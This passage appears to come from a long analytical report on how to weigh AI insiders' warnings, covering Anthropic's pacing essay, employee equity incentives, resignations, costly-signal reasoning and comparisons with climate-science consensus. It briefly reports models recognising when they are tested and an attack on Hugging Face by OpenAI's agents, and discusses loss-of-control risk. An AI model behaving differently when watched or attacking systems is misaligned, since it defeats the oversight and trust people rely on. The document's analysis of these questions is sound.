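Suspicious readers can point to the Anthropic co-founder's own statement that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down together, the leaders stay ahead, which is why The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants to restrict chip sales to China, which would also suit Anthropic.

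The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises nearly the opposite suspicion, that Amodei may have wanted to pre-empt government regulation by offering voluntary oversight that companies could control. The two critics agree that the essay is self-serving but disagree about whether Anthropic wants strict laws or wants to avoid them. Amodei's later proposals fit The Tribune's theory poorly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

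The essay's timing is some evidence that it was sincere. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and according to the Hindustan Times article, the essay could have led its bankers to lower the price or postpone the sale. A chief executive who cared only about the price would probably have avoided that risk. But Coxon had resigned four days earlier and put AI safety in the news, so staying silent that week might have hurt Anthropic's reputation for caution among employees and customers. Publishing the essay a month earlier would have been stronger evidence of sincerity.

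In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also announces that the company has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, and said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

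An outsider can roughly estimate the cost of such a delay. Reuters put Anthropic's value at about 40 times its sales over the past year, and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so its annual sales were a little over $40 billion. If the new model would have increased sales by 10%, a six-week delay would postpone about $500 million in revenue. That is a small amount for a company that had just raised $93.5 billion. Falling behind competitors could cost much more, and Amodei stresses that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

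There are three reasons to discount this sacrifice. He announced it 11 days after the shares began trading, too late to lower the price Anthropic received for them. Nobody outside the company can yet confirm that it would otherwise have been ready to start in November. He was also describing a limit on acceleration. In an interview quoted in Mint's *Anthropics IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, he compared AI development to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, and said Anthropic might choose 90.

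Some people who share Dario Amodei's fears are also unimpressed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic's spending plans will make the costly choices harder. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. Those commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to keep selling new models, whatever its chief executive believes.

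### What keeps employees quiet

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity that vests, meaning employees earn it over time. An employee with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $3 million by leaving after one year. Being fired for speaking out costs as much as resigning, so employees have a financial reason to stay silent even if nobody threatens them. They may also worry about their vested shares while the company is private, because they usually need its permission to sell them.

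In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which for many of them was worth more than everything else they owned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents bearing his signature that gave the company that power. OpenAI dropped the terms that month and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it.

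Anthropic acknowledged soon afterwards that some of its own severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company, and said former employees who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. Until then, the silence of former employees of either company was weak evidence that they approved of their old employer.

Some employees speak out and stay. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10% and saying that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He evidently did not think saying this would end his career there. A more junior employee, or one at another company, might be less confident.

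Resigning in public also has rewards, though rarely financial ones. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. In a hostile opinion piece, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) says that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Others who leave find work that suits their views. Free Press Journal reports that Josh Engels, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, left for METR because he saw a serious risk that current systems were not aligned well enough to improve themselves safely. People who take such jobs are usually paid much less than at a frontier company, but they gain respect from people whose opinions they value, which may matter a good deal to someone who already has enough money.

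### Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon

Three of the best-known departures differ in what the person knew and what it cost to leave.

| | Hinton | Kokotajlo | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Google, May 2023 | OpenAI, April 2024 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Time there | 10 years | About 2 years | 4 months |
| Knew at first hand | Research on neural networks | Forecasting and governance work, and some of the company's safety procedures | Pretraining at two companies, and what colleagues believed |
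| Gave up | A salary, at the age of 75 | A salary, and for a time his claim to about $1.7 million in equity | A salary, and equity due to vest in two months |
| Kept | His scientific reputation and earlier earnings | The equity, after OpenAI changed its terms | Equity in OpenAI |

Hinton gave up the least, since he was past the usual retirement age. He said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Press coverage had suggested that he left to criticise Google, but he said it had acted very responsibly. Other scientists can assess his reasons for worrying without access to company secrets. One reason was that many copies of a digital system can share what each learns, which people can't do. His resignation therefore made him freer to speak but added no evidence about the danger.

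Kokotajlo took the largest known financial risk. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement although he believed this would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He got it back only because the terms became a scandal. However, he was worried about AI before he joined, as his 2021 forecast suggests, so his fear did not begin with anything he learned there. His more specific claims better show what an insider can add. He told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after looking further. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project and has testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI.

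Coxon's case is the least straightforward. In a *Scoop* interview (Mills, 2026), he said that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true of Anthropic, but he still has equity in OpenAI, its main rival. It is unclear which way this should bias him. A scandal at Anthropic could help OpenAI, but Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and any regulation he helped bring about would apply to both. If his warning lowered the value of AI companies generally, he would lose money on his OpenAI shares.

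He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. This seems to conflict with his public statement that neither company was acting responsibly, but the two are consistent if he objects to the race itself. He expects companies under pressure to cut corners, and he does not think private companies should decide alone whether to build superintelligence. In that case, his charge of irresponsibility is a judgement about the industry and a prediction about its future, rather than a report of misconduct he witnessed at Anthropic.

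Other things he said were first-hand. He reported that models recognise when people are testing them and that researchers deal with this every day. He also said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger partly confirmed this, but his estimate covered a longer period, the next ten years. The Tribune conflates the two periods when it says an Anthropic engineer put the chance at more than 10% by the end of this decade.

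### What a sacrifice can show

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker's own interests, so it is harder to explain as self-serving. American courts normally exclude statements made outside court, but they can admit one from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it to be true. Under this rule, the harm is a sign that the speaker believed the statement, but the belief could still be wrong.

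The likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the chance that an insider comes to believe a claim if it is true, and *b* the chance if it is false. Suppose that insiders who do not believe it are *r* times as likely to announce it as those who do. The ratio for the announcement is then

$$\frac{a + r(1 - a)}{b + r(1 - b)}$$

If believers and non-believers are equally likely to make the claim, *r* is 1, the ratio is 1, and the announcement provides no evidence. If making the claim means giving up a fortune, *r* falls towards zero, because few people would do that for something they don't believe. The ratio then rises towards *a*/*b*, but can't exceed it however great the sacrifice.

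Nobody has had much practice at forecasting whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so insiders might have a 60% chance of believing such a forecast if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If non-believers are half as likely as believers to announce the forecast, an announcement is about 1.2 times as likely when the forecast is true as when it is false, which raises a listener's estimate of the risk from 10% to 12%. If insiders would lose so much by announcing it that only believers would do so, the ratio is 2 and the estimate rises to about 18%.

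A costly announcement is stronger evidence when it reports an observation. Someone who works with models every day might have a 95% chance of believing that the models recognise tests if this is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. A costly announcement of that belief is then 19 times as likely if the belief is true, which is enough to raise an estimate of its probability from 10% to about 68%. These figures are invented, but they show why Coxon's sacrifice should count for much more when he describes what he sees models do at work than when he predicts the fate of humanity.

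Many people have lost a great deal by acting on sincere but mistaken beliefs. In 2011, with no apparent financial motive, some followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping spent their savings advertising that Judgment Day would come on 21 May.

Resignations are also a poor way to find out what AI company employees think in general. Suppose that ten of a company's 5,000 employees resign with public warnings. That could happen if 2% of the staff are badly worried and one in ten of those leaves, or if 40% are badly worried and one in 200 of those leaves. So we can't tell from the number of resignations whether the fear is limited to a small group or widespread. And employees who think the company is managing the risk well have no reason to resign and announce it.

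The employees who stay are a selected group too. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers he knows at AI companies feel trapped. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes his explanation that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Others stay because they think the fears are overblown, or because their equity has not vested. Outsiders would learn more from an anonymous survey of current employees, run by someone the companies do not pay, than from either the resignations or the silence of those who stay.

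## How far the comparison with climate science holds

People on both sides of the AI risk debate compare it with the older debate over climate change, but draw opposite lessons. Some who warn about AI liken sceptics to climate deniers. Some sceptics reply that campaigners raise alarm about AI to attract money, as they think others did about climate change.

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman compares AI sceptics to climate deniers. The deniers, he says, first claimed that the climate wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and finally that it would cost too much to fix. He thinks AI sceptics have retreated in the same way, from "it only imitates" to "no serious business uses it" to "it's all a financial bubble". Some have, but different people made many of these claims, and people should drop a claim when the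 evidence turns against it. Most of Bregman's evidence also concerns what AI can do, and someone could accept all of it and still doubt that AI will escape human control.

Bender (2026) had already objected to the label in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, saying that it dismisses critics out of hand by portraying them as afraid, under-informed or engaged in wishful thinking. Even Yampolskiy, who draws the parallel with climate denial, calls doubt about superintelligent systems "skepticism" rather than denial, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that don't exist. In a later survey with Vemir Ambartsoumean, he applies "denialism" to people who dismiss the danger altogether and "skepticism" to those who only doubt its extent. This distinction is based on people's conclusions, so someone who had studied every argument carefully and found the risk negligible would count as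 a denialist.

David Wojick makes the opposite comparison. He is a senior adviser to CFACT, an American group that disputes climate policy. In a 2026 article he describes effective altruism as a funding machine whose recipients "raise the alarm they are being funded to address". He repeats a blog's count of 36 groups that together received almost half a billion dollars from Coefficient Giving. He calls this a familiar pattern in the environmental movement, where he says a bigger scare brings in more money.

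The incentive Wojick describes is real for campaign groups, whose donors might lose interest if the danger seemed to shrink. It applies less well to climate research, because an agency that funds ocean temperature measurements gets data whether the water warms or cools. Wojick also doesn't ask whether AI or climate change is dangerous. His own side has funders too; CFACT took money from ExxonMobil in the 2000s.

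### How researchers measured agreement about climate

In 2004 Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, tested whether official statements by scientific bodies were hiding dissent by examining the abstracts of 928 papers on climate change published between 1993 and 2003. About 75% accepted, openly or by implication, that people were changing the climate. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. No paper rejected the claim. The journal's *Erratum* (2005) corrected her search term from "climate change" to "global climate change". Benny Peiser, a critic, said he had found abstracts in the same database that disputed human causation. According to Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate science, he withdrew the criticism after others checked the papers.

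Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert credibility in climate change*, counted people instead of papers. They took 1,372 researchers who had helped write the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or signed a public statement for or against its main findings. Among those who published most on climate, 97–98% were convinced that people were causing the warming. About 80% of the unconvinced had published fewer than 20 climate papers, compared with under 10% of the convinced. The team also compared citations of each researcher's four most-cited papers on any subject. Mongabay (2010) reports that the convinced group's papers were cited about 64% more often.

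Critics objected that a signature is a crude guide to opinion, that the study left out everyone who had never declared a view, and that journals might be suppressing dissenters. Anderegg and colleagues answered that only three of the 1,372 people fell into both groups, two of them by mistake, and that ordinary surveys had found similar agreement. The objection about suppression is the most serious, because shutting dissenters out of journals would also make them look undistinguished. Anderegg and colleagues replied by comparing qualifications that journals don't control. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented doctorate in a natural science, compared with an estimated 5% of mainstream climate authors.

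The figure of 97% became famous through Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. Volunteers from Skeptical Science rated 11,944 abstracts without seeing who had written them. They found that 3,896 endorsed human causation, 78 rejected it, 40 were uncertain and 7,930 took no position. The consensus figure leaves out the last group:

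$$\frac{3{,}896}{3{,}896 + 78 + 40} \approx 97.1\%$$

Two volunteers rated each abstract, and they initially disagreed about its position in a third of cases. The raters themselves accepted the consensus. As a check, the team asked authors to rate their own papers, and by their ratings 97.2% of the papers that took a position endorsed the consensus. Only 14% of the authors replied, and low response rates also weaken surveys of AI researchers.

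The economist Richard Tol attacked the study in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014), calling its sample unrepresentative and its data poor, and a 2016 comment questioned how the volunteers had kept their ratings independent. These were reasonable questions about method, but Tol agreed that the literature "overwhelmingly supports" human causation. A reply by Cook's team traced his slightly lower estimate to a calculation error that added about 300 nonexistent papers rejecting human causation. At one point Tol also counted papers that took no position as failing to endorse it. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues objected in *Consensus on consensus* (2016) that this approach would find no consensus on plate tectonics, because geologists rarely state that they accept it.

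The choice of rule affects the size of the agreement. When Cook's team applied its stricter criteria to Oreskes's period and search term, 28% of abstracts endorsed human causation, compared with 75% in her study. But neither found any abstracts that rejected it. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, a 2021 update, found four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000.

Skeptical Science describes a 2009 survey in which agreement that people are warming the planet rose with expertise, from 47% of economic geologists and 64% of meteorologists to 97% of climate scientists who were actively publishing. One reader of Anderegg's reply found the 47% in some ways more impressive than the 97%, since many of those geologists worked for the oil industry. This is a fair point, because agreeing came close to speaking against their own interests.

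### Whether the same methods would work for AI

A search of AI papers for claims about extinction would be easy to run but hard to interpret. Suppose 300 of 10,000 abstracts discuss extinction, and 270 of those describe it as a serious risk. The formula, which leaves out abstracts that take no position, gives 90%, although 97% of the abstracts don't mention extinction. In climate science, Cook's team asked authors about papers whose abstracts took no position, and the authors said that more than half of those papers endorsed human causation. A researcher who wrote a paper on faster image recognition would probably say that it implies nothing about extinction either way. People who write papers about extinction have also usually chosen the subject because it worries them, while many sceptics respond in interviews, which the search would miss.

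A citation count like Anderegg's would favour the warnings about AI risk at the very top of the ranking, since Bengio and Hinton are among the most-cited scientists alive. But they, like LeCun, earned most of their citations for work on how neural networks learn, so the count would mainly measure expertise in AI capabilities.

It is also unclear what counts as greater expertise on AI risk. An outsider can see that a publishing climatologist is closer to the question of climate change than a meteorologist is. The people closest to the question of AI risk are safety researchers, many of whom entered the field because they were already worried. Some climatologists may have chosen their field for a similar reason, but they can point to measurements that keep agreeing with the theory, and AI safety researchers can't yet point to evidence as strong.

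A more basic difference is that the two surveys asked about different things. The 97% figure measures agreement that people are causing global warming. It doesn't cover how bad the warming will be, and Oreskes wrote in 2004 that the question of what to do was still open. The AI Impacts surveys asked about the worst possible outcome, and 51% of the latest respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Climate scientists' answers would probably vary widely too if they were asked how likely warming is to wipe out humanity. A closer match for the climate question would be "AI systems sometimes pursue goals their developers did not intend". AI researchers might well agree on that almost unanimously, and a sceptic about extinction could agree with them.

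### Records, theory and checked predictions

Climate scientists agree largely because they have a theory that others can test. In 1859 John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if the air contained more of it. Thermometer readings allow estimates of global temperature back to about 1850, and ice cores preserve air from up to 800,000 years ago.

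Computer models have faced a direct test as well. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations. A projection can miss because its physics is wrong, or because its authors guessed wrong about how much people would emit. To separate the two, the team compared how much warming each model produced for a given push on the climate:

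$$\text{TCR} = F_{2\times} \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here Δ*T* is the warming over some period and Δ*F* is the change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. The result, the transient climate response, is roughly the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade from 0.6 watts of extra forcing, but the world warmed by 0.2°C from 0.4 watts. The projected warming was 50% too high, but both cases give a response of 1.85°C, so the error was in the assumed emissions rather than the physics. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection ran too warm mainly because he assumed more methane and other gases than people later emitted.

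Climate models made predictions that could have failed, and most proved accurate. This answers part of the attack in The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, which accuses both climate and AI alarmists of making predictions that no outcome could refute, although some public figures did give dates for an ice-free Arctic that have passed. On AI, the newsletter mainly cites evidence that mass unemployment has not arrived. That evidence counts against Senator Bernie Sanders's job forecasts, which the newsletter is targeting, but has little bearing on whether a more capable system could escape control.

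Warnings about AI lack a comparable theory. Bregman sets the carbon dioxide graph from Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* beside METR's graph of how long a coding task AI can complete, and finds METR's scarier because it climbs faster. Physics connects carbon dioxide levels to temperature, but nothing similar connects the length of a coding task to the chance that people lose control of AI. AI forecasts could be divided in the same way that Hausfather's team divided climate forecasts, into how capable systems become and how systems of a given capability behave. Nearly all the scored forecasts concern capability. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is evidence about behaviour, but it is a short record to base predictions on.

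Climate scientists made a good forecast before most of the evidence came in, using physics they already shared. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC's 2021 estimate was 2.5 to 4°C, which is inside that range. Researchers who study AI catastrophe have not agreed on an equivalent to that physics, so their field is not simply where climate science was before the warming became obvious.

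The evidence on AI risk is weaker than the evidence on climate change, which undermines confident warnings and confident reassurances equally. Waiting for stronger evidence may also be more dangerous with AI. Yampolskiy compares a sudden leap to superintelligence to a rise of 100°C in a week, which would leave no time for decades of measurements. The comparison shows why speed matters, but not that AI will develop that fast, and experts dispute whether such a leap is possible.

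### Who gained from doubt

In the climate dispute, the industry with the most to lose paid to spread doubt. Cook's 2013 paper mentions a 1991 campaign in which the Western Fuels Association, a coal supplier, spent $510,000 to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Erik Conway followed a few physicists who had disputed the evidence on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and then global warming. One was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who had run a research programme for a tobacco company. These men had real credentials in other fields, so they were trespassers in Ballantyne's sense. Oreskes and Conway think that hostility to regulation, formed during the Cold War, drove them more than money did, so the funders had found people who already believed what they wanted the public to hear.

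In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked the forecasts that Exxon's own scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the test, 63–83% of the forecasts were accurate, and on average they predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade. In 1997 the company's chairman, Lee Raymond, nevertheless told an oil congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier.

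AI executives have done almost the reverse of what Raymond did. Altman and Amodei have said that their technology might end civilisation while asking investors to fund more of it. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) points out that even the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophic risks, always played them down. He also contrasts AI companies with the cigarette companies that agreed in 1953 to keep asking for more research. He thinks AI executives talk about future catastrophe so that politicians will neglect present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

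Kayser-Bril's best evidence is that official documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the executives' warning and then praised the industry's voluntary rules. That shows that the warning reached politicians, but it does not show what the executives intended. Kayser-Bril thinks they more likely seized on a useful narrative than met in secret to plan one. He also cites a lawsuit over addictive products in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence of harm was too weak, as tobacco companies used to do. That is a reason not to treat the industry as a single speaker, because a technology company can stress distant dangers, deny present ones, or do both.

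Seth Baum, who directs a research institute on global catastrophes, expected something closer to the climate pattern. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), he judged that most doubt about superintelligence was honest intellectual debate. But he thought companies could have a strong profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation. He expected that a campaign to do this would probably succeed, because the subject is so uncertain and companies could quote plenty of sincere sceptics. The donors behind Leading the Future and the officials who attacked effective altruism in 2026 fit this forecast fairly well, but Anthropic, which paid for a campaign on the other side, does not.

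Baum suggested remedies, several of which Yampolskiy quotes. Honest sceptics could decline speaking invitations where a political campaign would use them. Everyone could put "analysis before conclusions", which is also good advice for people who warn about AI risk. Baum also wants researchers to redouble their efforts to build a scientific consensus on superintelligence and then draw attention to it. This is riskier, because outsiders can learn less from a consensus that researchers set out to produce and publicise.

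### Three bodies that assess the evidence

Governments created the IPCC in 1988 to summarise climate research. AI has two newer counterparts. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Wojick notes that the panel's first report came out in July 2026. The panel only writes assessments and has no power over any company, though he fears "UN AI police".

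| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau selects them | Britain chose Bengio as chair, and he leads a team of independent writers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who reviews the text | Outside experts, then experts and governments together | Outside experts and an advisory panel that governments nominate | The founding resolution leaves this largely to the panel |
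| Who has the last word | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair and writers | The panel |
| How readers see disagreement | Fixed terms for confidence and probability | Mostly descriptions of where experts differ | The resolution sets no scale |

The IPCC's procedure is slow. Its 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who dealt with more than 78,000 review comments. Line-by-line approval also lets governments soften a summary, but it gives outsiders an unusual kind of evidence. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters accepted a text that calls human influence on the climate "unequivocal", even though they had strong reasons to resist that word.

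Neither AI body offers such a test. Governments vote on the UN panel's members but do not approve its findings, and the United States voted against the appointments in February 2026. Bengio, who chairs the AI Safety Report, is among the best-known people warning about AI. A sceptic can fairly ask how much his judgement shaped the choice of writers and emphasis, as people who warn about AI would surely ask if LeCun were the chair. On loss of control, though, the 2025 edition reported a range of expert opinion rather than presenting Bengio's view as settled. Some experts found the scenario implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

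The IPCC could not have written that sentence about the cause of global warming. It uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. No such term could accurately summarise the views of experts who disagree as much as those in the AI report, so describing the disagreement was probably the better choice.

### Telling people what experts think

Many people don't know that climate scientists agree. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* cites a 2013 survey in which only 22% of American adults put the agreement above 80%. In the paper's experiments, giving people a number changed their estimates more than using a phrase such as "an overwhelming majority", and the number had more effect if people had to guess first.

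Changing people's estimate of the scientific consensus doesn't always change much else. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, people who learned what scientists thought became more likely to believe that warming was happening and caused by humans, but not more supportive of immediate policy or more willing to donate. 65% of them doubted that the figures represented all knowledgeable scientists, mostly because the survey covered only those who published in top journals. Većkalov and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with over 10,000 people in 27 countries. Hearing about the consensus corrected people's estimates of it and slightly raised belief and worry, but did not directly increase support for public action.

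Dissenters can push the estimate back down. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* describes the Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which claimed to refute the climate consensus. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed. In the paper's experiments, people resisted such material better if someone had first explained the trick of presenting fake experts. Anyone using this method has to decide which experts are fake, which is much harder in the AI dispute. When Sacks tells people to expect alarm from a "Doomer Industrial Complex", he is attempting a similar inoculation, whether or not the alarm is false.

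Accusations of a financial motive may have less effect than accusers hope. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read a scientist's claim and someone else's disagreement with it. They believed the claim slightly less when the dissenter had relevant expertise (an average rating of 5.94 instead of 6.24). A conflict of interest on the dissenter's part made no statistically significant difference to participants' belief in the claim.

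There is little comparable research on AI. Yampolskiy passes on advice from a study of how to introduce the public to AI risk, which recommends citing credible people such as Stephen Hawking, Russell and Bill Gates and avoiding vivid disaster scenarios. Hawking was a physicist and Gates made his name in business, so both would do badly on the tests of expertise that climate researchers apply to dissenters. The advice concerns what persuades an audience, so it doesn't help a listener judge what is true.

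Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people. In experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophic AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This counts against the claim that such talk distracts the public, but Kayser-Bril's claim is about politicians.

None of these studies measures what people conclude after learning how far AI researchers agree. Such an experiment would be easy to run, but its message would be harder to choose than "97% of climate scientists agree". One group could read that the median researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and another that about half of researchers give less than 10%. Both statements fit the latest AI Impacts survey, but they might give readers quite different impressions of what experts believe.
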